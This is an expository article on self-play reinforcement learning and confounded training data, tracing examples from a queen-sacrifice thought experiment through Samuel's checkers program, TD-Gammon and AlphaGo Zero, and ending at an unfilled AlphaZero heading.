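# Self-play training and its failures when the training distribution is confounded

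## What self-play is, and what it means for training data to be confounded

Self-play is a way of training an artificial agent against or alongside current or past copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Programmers used it for checkers in the 1950s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models.

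An agent that plays itself generates its own training data and needs no human examples. AlphaZero, the board-game program that DeepMind announced in 2017, received no instruction beyond the rules of the game, as *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) recounts. This matters because human records can mislead a learner even when every entry is accurate. The training distribution (the situations, actions and outcomes an agent learns from, with their frequencies) is confounded when two things in it are correlated for a reason the learner cannot see. For instance, an expert's move and its success may both depend on something that the expert knew and the record omits. A program can then predict the record very well and still choose badly. Self-play removes some confounding, because an agent that makes its own moves finds out what they lead to, but it leaves other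 kinds in place and can introduce new ones.

### The loop

In its simplest form, self-play repeats four steps. A policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent chooses its next action, plays both sides of a game. The program records the positions, the moves and the final result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's less probable. The adjusted policy then plays both sides of the next game.

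Noughts and crosses is small enough to trace through the loop. The first policy moves at random, so when one side completes a line, it is mostly because the other failed to block. The first update therefore favours moves that complete lines. In the next round both copies complete a line whenever they can, so a failure to block now loses at once, and the record contains many such losses. By the following round, the copies have begun to block. The program learned this without being told to, because its opponent was a copy of itself and had improved enough to win when it didn't block.

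Zhang and colleagues describe a more general procedure, in which the program keeps a population of policies. In each iteration, it trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the population, adds that policy to the population, measures how the members perform against one another, and updates the rule for drawing opponents. The simple loop is the special case in which the program always draws the newest member.

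The learning signal is the reward, a number that the environment returns after an action. In chess it is usually zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the reward comes so late, most programs also learn a value function, which estimates the expected result from a given position. If 100 games from some position end in 70 wins, 10 draws and 20 losses, its value is (70 − 20)/100 = 0.5. This value depends on who plays the rest of the game. An extra pawn may matter little between beginners, who will both blunder away more than a pawn before the end, but a great deal between masters. In self-play, a program learns the expected result when copies of itself finish the game.

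### Playing well, and playing well against oneself

Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both deny the crime and 7 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he serves 1 year and the other serves 8.

A player's best response is the strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. In the dilemma, confessing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does (7 years instead of 8 if the other confesses, 1 instead of 2 if the other denies). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would prefer the 2 years they would each get if both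 denied. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it isn't necessarily good for any of the players. In two-player zero-sum games, it is a natural target for training because a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each gesture a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero.

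Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent gains against the policy, on average. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always choose paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so the policy's exploitability is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 per round. The exploitability of a player who always chooses rock is 1.

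When a player who always chooses rock plays a copy of itself, every round is a draw, and two perfect players would also break even on average. In any symmetric zero-sum game, a policy breaks even on average against its own copy, however bad it is, so its self-play results don't show how exploitable it is. Exposing the weakness of always choosing rock requires an opponent that plays paper.

### A program that gives away its queen

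In this invented example, with invented numbers, a program learns chess from the games of grandmasters. For each kind of move, it records how often the player who made it went on to win. The games include 100 queen sacrifices, moves in which a grandmaster gave up the queen for less than it was worth. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of what grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero, calls queen sacrifices rare and notes that they go against the principle of not trading a more valuable piece for less valuable ones. Grandmasters break this principle when they have a reason, and in 95 of the 100 cases the position contained a winning combination, a forced sequence of moves that the player had worked out beforehand.

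Suppose a sacrifice always wins if there is a combination and always loses if there is none. Players in the record who gave up their queen then won 95 percent of the time. If ordinary moves go with a win about half the time, giving up the queen has the highest win rate of any kind of move in the record, so the program does it at the first opportunity. But only 2 in every 100 positions contain a combination, so a program that sacrifices at random loses 98 games out of 100.

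The two rates fit together without contradiction. Suppose that the 100 sacrifices come from 10,000 positions in which giving up the queen was possible.

| | Winning combination | No winning combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the record | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Grandmasters' sacrifices | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sacrifices at random | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The grandmasters sacrificed the queen in 95 of the 200 positions with a combination, and in only 5 of the 9,800 without one. In the other 105 positions with a combination, they had another good move or missed their chance. The combination is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both an action and the outcome. It led the grandmasters to sacrifice the queen and also won them the game, so in the record the sacrifice appears to have caused the win.

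A program that only copied the grandmasters' frequencies would do less damage, since it would give up its queen in only 1 position of 100. But if it could not recognise a combination, it would make those sacrifices at random and win 2 percent of them, the same rate as any random sacrifices. *Deep Pepper* (2018), a paper on a chess-learning program, mentions real failures of this sort in its review of earlier work. It says that some early engines imitated grandmaster games and failed because the data held no negative examples for sacrifices of major pieces, and that the engines still did not play strongly after some programmers added constraints by hand. This is a passing remark and weaker evidence than a documented experiment, but it describes the same gap in the data as the second row of the table.

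### Observing and intervening

Statisticians use different notation for the two rates. P(win | sacrifice) is the probability of a win among the cases where someone was observed to sacrifice. P(win | do(sacrifice)) is the probability of a win under an intervention, meaning that the move is set independently of its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference in terms of populations, where an observation restricts attention to the cases in which the action occurred, while an intervention concerns what would follow if the action were taken in all cases.

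Write c for whether a combination exists. Both quantities average the same two success rates, 1 with a combination and 0 without, but they weight them differently:

P(win | sacrifice) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

P(win | do(sacrifice)) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

The weights in the upper line are P(c | sacrifice), the frequency of combinations among positions where grandmasters sacrificed. The weights in the lower line are P(c), the frequency of combinations among all positions. The difference between the lines also follows from the full model of the record, which is the product of three factors: how often combinations occur, P(c); how players respond to them, P(sacrifice | c); and what results, P(win | sacrifice, c). Intervening removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged.

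Confounding can also make a good action look bad. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients given the expensive one will have worse outcomes, and a program trained on hospital records that omit how ill the patients were would advise against it.

More data of the same kind does not help. Going from 100 recorded sacrifices to 10,000 cuts the sampling error of the 95 percent estimate from about 2 percentage points to about 0.2, which only makes the program more confident in the wrong number. Kaddour and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if one can compute it from purely statistical quantities. If it is not identifiable, no amount of data will isolate it. One remedy is to record the missing variable. A program that could tell which positions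 held a combination would sort the 100 sacrifices into 95 that all won and 5 that all lost. In chess this is possible in principle, because the combination is hidden only from a learner too weak to calculate far enough to find it.

The other remedy is to act, as a program does in self-play. The program gives up its queen in its own games, for reasons unrelated to combinations, and loses about 98 percent of the time. Its estimate of the sacrifice's success rate falls, but how fast depends on how it uses the old record. If it pools the 100 grandmaster sacrifices with 1,000 of its own, the success rate is (95 + 20)/1,100, or about 10 percent. With 10,000 of its own, it is about 3 percent. A program that starts from the rules alone has no grandmaster record, so its estimate comes only from its own games.

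The figure of 2 percent assumes an opponent who takes the queen and can win with it. In the first rounds of self-play, the opponent is as unskilled as the program, so giving away a queen does much less harm. Intervening stops the hidden cause from influencing the move, but the answer still holds only for the opponents the agent met. Giving up the queen is also sometimes a good move. As a program learns to take the board into account, it learns separate values for separate positions and starts making some sacrifices again. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* analyses a line in which AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and then goes on developing its pieces, for a strategic purpose rather than a forced win.

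### Where confounding enters

Recorded data misleads a learner when whoever produced it knew more than the record shows. In chess, a stronger learner can work out the missing knowledge from the board, but in many other settings the record doesn't contain enough to recover it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader whose private information makes every trade profitable. An imitator without that information profits half the time. A log of poker hands that lists the bets but omits the bettor's own cards has the same fault, because large bets will seem to win money by themselves. The problem comes from information that the actor saw and the learner doesn't. Omitting a card that the bettor hadn't seen either doesn't cause it, because that card could not have influenced the bet.

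An agent's own games can also be confounded, even though the agent has access to everything it acted on, if two features almost always occur together in them. Suppose a chess program castles early and exchanges queens in 9,997 of 10,000 games, and wins most of them. The other three games are far too few to show which habit helps it win, and the value function may give all the credit to the wrong one. The common cause is the policy, which chooses both. Image classifiers make a similar error when they recognise cows on alpine pasture but miss them on a beach, an example that Kaddour and colleagues reproduce. Unlike the classifier, the chess program could test which habit matters by castling and keeping the queens on. But a policy that has settled into one way of playing seldom does this, and the error doesn't hurt its results until an opponent lets it do only one of the two.

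An agent's own data can also hide a variable outright. Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, and some of these models predict the future from a starting state and a list of actions, leaving out what the agent observed in between. Kaddour and colleagues report that Rezende and colleagues showed such models can be confounded. The policy used the intermediate observations to choose its actions, so the actions in the data carry information about observations that the model never receives, and the predictions can fail once the policy changes. This problem can arise in environments with chance events, but not in chess, where the starting position and the moves determine everything that follows.

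Confounding can also enter through an environment or a score that rewards something correlated with the goal. A programmer who finds wins too rare a signal might reward a chess program for every piece it captures. In human games, the side that has captured more pieces usually wins, partly because stronger players are better at both capturing and winning. In self-play, the program's moves are interventions, and its estimate of how they affect the score may be accurate. But the score measures the wrong thing, so more self-play only makes the program better at capturing pieces. Training may not reveal the fault, because the opponent is a copy with the same reward and also pursues captures instead of checkmate.

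## The first self-play learners: checkers and backgammon, 1959 to 1998

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the first programs that improved by playing itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether having more of it was good or bad.

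The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as one side's lead in pieces or how far its pieces had advanced. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

Two copies of the program played each other. One adjusted its coefficients after every move, while the other kept the same coefficients for the whole game. The learning copy compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from there, and changed its coefficients to bring the two scores closer. If the learning copy won the game, the fixed copy took over its coefficients, so the next opponent was stronger.

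The move-by-move adjustment only made each position's score agree with later scores, without using the game's result. Scoring every position as zero would achieve this perfectly but give no way to distinguish good positions from bad ones. Samuel guarded against this by giving the lead in pieces a large, fixed coefficient, which tied the scores to something that usually goes with winning.

Learning still stalled, which Samuel attributed to secondary maxima, meaning sets of coefficients that no small change would improve although much better sets existed elsewhere. After the learning copy lost a fixed number of games, usually three, the program changed that copy's largest coefficient to zero to move it away from the secondary maximum. Samuel could also restore earlier coefficients by hand. His diagnosis may be incomplete, because zeroing the largest coefficient would also help a program whose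 scores had become consistent with one another but had little to do with winning.

The resulting program played the middle game well but openings and endings poorly, and strong amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". Its best-known success, a win over the checkers player Robert Nealey, is poor evidence of strength. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which rechecks the game with the much stronger program Chinook, finds that the position was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then made a blunder that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed it. Samuel's second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, relied on book learning, which treats the moves in published games as correct. He thought the new methods were much better than the old weighted sum, though the program still could not outplay masters.

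### How TD-Gammon learned

Researchers later mostly gave up on self-play. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, blame problems of scale and weak internal representations. They add that self-playing learners usually developed brittle strategies that did poorly against experts and other programs. The exception was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s.

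In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the far end, and two or more pieces on a point block the opponent. The first player to take all their pieces off the board wins, and the win counts double (a gammon) if the loser has taken none off. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn ahead means considering several hundred continuations. A backgammon program therefore depends on judging positions well. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned this from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

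TD-Gammon learned from its own games instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network with one input for each fact about the board, such as the number of White pieces on a given point. A middle layer of hidden units computes weighted sums of the inputs and squashes each sum into a number between 0 and 1. Four output units do the same with the hidden units' values to estimate the chances that White or Black will win an ordinary game or a gammon. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every position it could move to and picks the one with the best expected result for the side to move.

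The weights change by temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton developed. It treats the difference between two successive predictions as an error and corrects the earlier predictions towards the later one. For a single output, the rule is:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Here w is the network's weights, t numbers the positions in the game, and Yₜ is the network's estimate at position t. The learning rate α is a small constant that scales each weight update. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how much the estimate at position k would change if each weight rose slightly. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At λ = 0 it applies only to the latest estimate, and at λ = 1 it applies to every earlier estimate in full.

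Take a single weight, with invented numbers. The network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 in three successive positions, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. The first two gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, so a small rise in the weight raises the first estimate by a tenth as much and the second by a fifth as much. Once the third estimate is in, the weight changes by:

0.1 × (0.65 − 0.55) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.0025

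This nudges both earlier estimates upwards, because White's position turned out better than the network had predicted. If White wins on the next move, the actual result, 1, takes the place of the next estimate. With a gradient of 0.125 for the third position, the weight then changes by:

0.1 × (1 − 0.65) × (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125) = 0.00875

This last step corrects the estimates using actual game results, which Samuel's adjustment never did. Over many games, the correction spreads from final positions back to earlier ones.

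The network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy pieces, avoid leaving its own pieces alone and build blocking points. Tesauro notes that a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express these ideas, and that such a sum plays better than a typical human beginner. Later the network learned when these ideas stop applying. For example, a point that is valuable for blocking early in the game becomes a liability once the player's other pieces have gone past it.

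### Results, and the openings that experts changed

The best network given only the raw board as input had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon without having seen an expert game. The versions that challenged top players also received Neurogammon's hand-crafted features, which encode concepts human experts use, so their strength doesn't show what self-play can do without human knowledge.

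TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in late 1991, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained longer and searched further ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games and lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. These samples are small for a game that depends so much on dice, but experts who studied the program's individual moves also rated it highly. Kit Woolsey, one of the best players in the world, judged its positional play far better than his own and claimed an advantage only in small technical areas.

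The program reached this level even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between a master's move and a slightly worse one. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between on one turn are similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount. If it overrates two moves by a tenth of a point each, it still ranks them correctly.

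TD-Gammon also changed how people open the game. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of making a strong point next turn. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured "splitting" the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

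A program that imitated experts would have had trouble finding this mistake. When nearly every expert slots, few recorded games begin with a split, and the players who chose to split may differ from the rest in other ways. TD-Gammon's analysis used rollouts, in which a program finishes the game thousands of times from each candidate move, with fresh dice each time, and compares the average results. A rollout is an intervention in the same sense as in the queen-sacrifice example, because the program tries both moves regardless of which one a player would have chosen.

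A rollout still measures how well a move works when the program itself plays out the rest of the game. Tesauro considered this a minor concern because rollouts by much weaker programs had proved reliable in most ordinary positions. Human tournaments also provide separate evidence for the opening moves. The evidence is weaker for TD-Gammon's choice in a position from the 1988 World Cup final, which differed from the choices of Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, and three expert commentators. TD-Gammon's move came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point in rollouts, but the program had played those games itself.

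### Dice, and the dispute over why it worked

Tesauro attributed part of TD-Gammon's success to the dice. In a game without chance, two copies that always play the moves they rate highest can repeat the same few lines. They may settle on a terrible strategy whose value estimates are still consistent within the positions it produces. He cites problems of this kind in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice regularly lead to positions that neither copy's strategy would otherwise produce. They also help to separate features that a policy would otherwise always combine, like the castling and queen exchange in the earlier chess example, because a roll often makes the usual plan impossible.

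Dice and the rule that pieces move only forwards unless hit also bring even random games to an end, so an untrained network always receives a result to learn from. Dice make the value function smoother too, because a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only a little. In chess, by contrast, moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

Pollack and Blair argued that the game and the self-play setup mattered more than temporal-difference learning. To test this, they trained a network of 3,980 weights by hill-climbing, a much cruder method. They started with every weight at zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had it play the current champion. At first, a challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly but then declined to mediocre play, because weaker challengers kept replacing better champions by luck.

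Two changes reduced the role of luck. The networks played games in pairs, swapping sides and using the same dice. When a challenger succeeded, the champion's weights moved only 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. The share of games a challenger had to win also rose during training. After 100,000 rounds the champion won about 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45 percent, and they considered this level of play similar to that of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

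They also trained networks against fixed opponents of three strengths. Networks learned quickly against the weakest opponent until they began to win easily, but slowly against the strongest until they began to win some games. A network that played against its own current champion did better than those trained against any of the fixed opponents, because its opponent stayed close to its own level.

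Self-play can also settle into what Pollack and Blair call a mediocre stable state. They treat training as a game between a student and a teacher, in which the student tries to avoid correction. When one program fills both roles, it can do so by steering for draws or by always playing the same kind of game. In their view, randomness alone does not prevent this. Monopoly has dice, but an early lead in property tends to grow, so later moves matter less. In backgammon, they estimated that each side's chance of winning usually stays between 15 and 85 percent as long as the two sides can still hit each other. Almost every move can therefore affect the result, and the learner can find out whether it was a good one.

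Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the two methods had not produced similar players. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as in Pollack and Blair's network, won 56 percent, and the one with 40 won 60 percent. He estimated that the gap between 56 percent and the 40 to 45 percent won by Pollack and Blair's network equals 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average human player and a world-class one.

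Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs. Pubeval consists of two such sums, one for general play and one for the final race, so a network that had learned anything more complex should have beaten it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41 percent of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still so small that the hidden units did little more than add up their inputs.

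His figures show that the two methods did not reach similar levels, but part of Pollack and Blair's explanation could still be right. Backgammon may be easy to start learning by self-play because a weighted sum already plays it fairly well, and temporal-difference learning may account for the progress beyond that. Neither side tested the role of the dice directly, for instance by training the same network on a version of backgammon with fixed rolls, so the importance of reversals of fortune is still a plausible conjecture.

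### Which trainer a learner needs

In a game without dice, a self-play learner needs another source of varied positions. Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, studied possible sources using Hoyle, a program that learned many board games. In *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search*, Epstein (1993) observed that a learner can visit only a small fraction of the positions in a challenging game. She argued that some positions, which she called key nodes, matter much more than others for becoming an expert, and that they occur in clusters. On this view, a program could play an enormous number of games and still miss the key nodes.

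In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) compared different kinds of opponents as trainers. An excellent opponent kept the learner to the same few lines of play, which prepared it badly for opponents who played differently. Random moves added variety but did not reliably lead to the positions that mattered. A program that directed its own training could overlook important situations, because its own move choices determined which positions it saw. The most effective method was "lesson and practice" training, which alternates short sessions against an expert with longer sessions of self-play. The expert takes the learner to positions it would not have found alone, and the learner then explores around them in self-play.

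By 1998, researchers knew that a program could learn to play a difficult game well without any expert games. They also knew that the positions it learned from depended on the game and on how it played. For games without dice, Tesauro suggested random starting positions or some randomness in the choice of moves, and early work on Go and Othello had already found such noise important. Programs for Go and chess did not match his success in backgammon until 2016 to 2018.

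## Go and chess without human games, 2016 to 2018

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and each tries to finish with control of more of the board. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal options per turn, compared with about 80 moves and 35 options in chess. Programs could not search that many continuations, and programmers had no reliable way to judge a position without playing it out. By 2015 the best programs had reached only the level of strong amateurs.

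In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Both versions had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

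### How AlphaGo combined imitation with self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training. They first trained a policy network to imitate strong players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 of their games on an online Go server. The network correctly predicted 57 percent of the moves in positions held back from training, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result.

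This network had learned which moves strong players make, whether or not those moves win. In the second stage, a copy of it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each update made all the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Playing older versions kept the network from adapting only to its latest opponent. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80 percent of games against the network it had started from. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead.

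The third stage trained a value network to estimate who would win from a given position if the second-stage policy played both sides. In a match, AlphaGo ran a look-ahead search that used a policy network to suggest which moves to examine and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

The imitating network worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger network from the second stage. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The stronger network's games gave better training data for judging positions. AlphaGo therefore learned to suggest moves from human games and learned much of its judgement of positions from self-play.

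### Why the value network memorised human games

DeepMind tried training a value network in the obvious way, by labeling every position in the human games with the game's final result. The network did much worse on new positions than on those it had trained on. The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual results.

| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
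|---|---|---|
| Whole human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. The 29.4 million positions came from 160,000 games, about 184 per game, so they had only 160,000 separate results. A network could lower its training error by recognising a game from some distinctive arrangement of stones and recalling who had won it. If that arrangement had nothing to do with the win, it would not help the network predict the result of a new game.

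To remove this shortcut, the program generated more than 30 million self-play games and kept a single position from each. In each game, the imitating network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the second-stage policy finished the game for both sides. The value network learned from the position just after the random move, labelled with the final result. The gap between the two errors fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The absolute errors are harder to compare because the new positions came from human games in one test and self-play games in the other.

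Taking one position from each human game would have left only 160,000 examples. Self-play made it practical to use one position per game because the program could produce as many games as it needed. The random move was also an intervention, so the network could learn how a badly placed stone affects the outcome of the game, even where a strong player would never have put one.

The human games were also confounded by differences in skill. Of these games, 35.4 percent were handicap games, in which the weaker player usually starts with extra stones. The difference in skill affects both the number of extra stones and who wins. A value network given the stones but not the players' ranks may therefore learn that extra stones are worth little, since the players who had them were usually weaker. In self-play both sides are about equally strong, so this bias disappears. The bias is inferred from how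 handicaps work, however, and Silver and colleagues attribute the network's failure to memorisation.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind (2017) gave a practical motive for doing without human games: human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced AlphaGo's three stages with a single loop and its separate networks with one. From the current position and the seven before it, this network computes a probability p for each move and a value v, the expected result for the player to move, between −1 and +1. Its weights start out random. The loop then repeats five steps:

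1. The program plays games against itself and chooses each move with a Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that the network guides.
2. It scores each finished game by the rules. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. For every position, it stores the move probabilities π that the search produced, together with z.
4. It adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
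5. It tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network takes over the playing only if it wins more than 55 percent of them, which guards against the lucky replacements that had troubled Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment.

The search in the first step runs 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down through a tree of positions that earlier simulations have already examined. At each one, it follows the move with the highest score:

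score = Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in the position, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as N grows, so Q then matters more.

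When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update Q and N for every move on the path. After the last simulation, π gives each move a probability according to how often the search tried it.

In the fourth step, the program lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error between the actual result and the predicted one. The second, −πᵀ log p, multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large weights to discourage memorisation, where θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and c is a small constant.

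Go has no dice, so the program added randomness to vary its games. It sampled each of the first 30 moves of a game from π, then played the most-visited move for the rest of the game. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search could try moves the network had given low probabilities.

### How search improves on the network it starts from

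In this invented example, a player has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and it values the position after A at +0.4 and after B at +0.1. The opponent has only one legal reply to each move, which ends the game. The player loses after A and wins after B, so the network rates the wrong move higher.

The first five simulations below use k = 1 and give all values from the player's point of view. Both scores start at zero, so the program breaks the tie by choosing the move with the higher probability.

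| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.4 (network's estimate) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | −1 (game lost) |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.28 | B | +0.1 (network's estimate) |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.27 | B | +1 (game won) |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.68 | B | +1 (game won) |

The second simulation goes one move deeper and finds the loss. This lowers A's average to −0.3, so the search turns to B and finds the win. After ten simulations, the search has tried A twice and B eight times, so π is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the reverse of the network's probabilities.

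Training then moves p towards π. The second term of the loss is 1.33 with the old probabilities and falls to 0.50 once they match π. If the player chooses B and wins, training on the first term also raises the network's value for the starting position. The next search from this position will start out favoring B.

In this tree, the corrections came from finished games. In the middle of a real game, most simulations stop long before the end and rely on the network's estimates. Search then helps only if those estimates of later positions are more accurate than the network's choice among the current moves. Positions near the end of a game are easier to evaluate, and better estimates can spread backwards from there, as they did in TD-Gammon.

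Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's final network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

### Self-play against human games

To compare the two sources of data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the human games from the online server. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the network trained by self-play for three days predicted 49.0 percent. The self-play program was nevertheless the stronger player, beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

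The results for predicting who won the professional games are less clear. According to the main text, the human-trained network did better, but its error in the detailed results is 0.207, against 0.177 for the self-play network, which would mean that it did worse. The human-trained network also complicates the earlier account of memorisation. It learned from whole human games, yet its error was only 0.177 on training positions and 0.185 on new ones. Its designers had trained one network to predict both moves and results, and gave errors about results only a hundredth of the usual weight. Sampling one position per game was therefore one of several remedies for memorisation.

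AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that programs based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). But the score does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping human games, because the two programs also had different networks. In separate tests on identical training data, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

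A match against AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. But it first learned from human games, and it kept hand-crafted features and rollouts from earlier versions. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat it 89–11. A program could therefore become superhuman without human games, but the result does not establish that those games had held Master back, because the features and rollouts differed too.

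AlphaGo Zero's style of play suggests that some human habits were limiting. During training it rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners, but later it played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. These differences resemble TD-Gammon's departure from experts' opening moves in backgammon, though how often a program plays a sequence against itself is weaker evidence that the sequence is good than TD-Gammon's tournament results were for its openings.

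The exact rules of Go made all of this possible. AlphaGo Zero could always compute which moves were legal, the position after any move, and who had won. During training it used a precise version of the scoring rules, because the rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. Both players see the whole board, so a strong enough program could work out everything an expert's move depends on. Success under these conditions is good evidence that self-play can overcome the habits and oversights of human players. It provides little evidence about how self-play performs with records whose authors had information the learner can never recover, or in games with a faulty simulator or score.

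A program's results against copies of itself can also overstate its strength. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculations because "self-play bias" would otherwise have inflated the ratings. Researchers later found weaknesses that self-play had missed in similar Go programs.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

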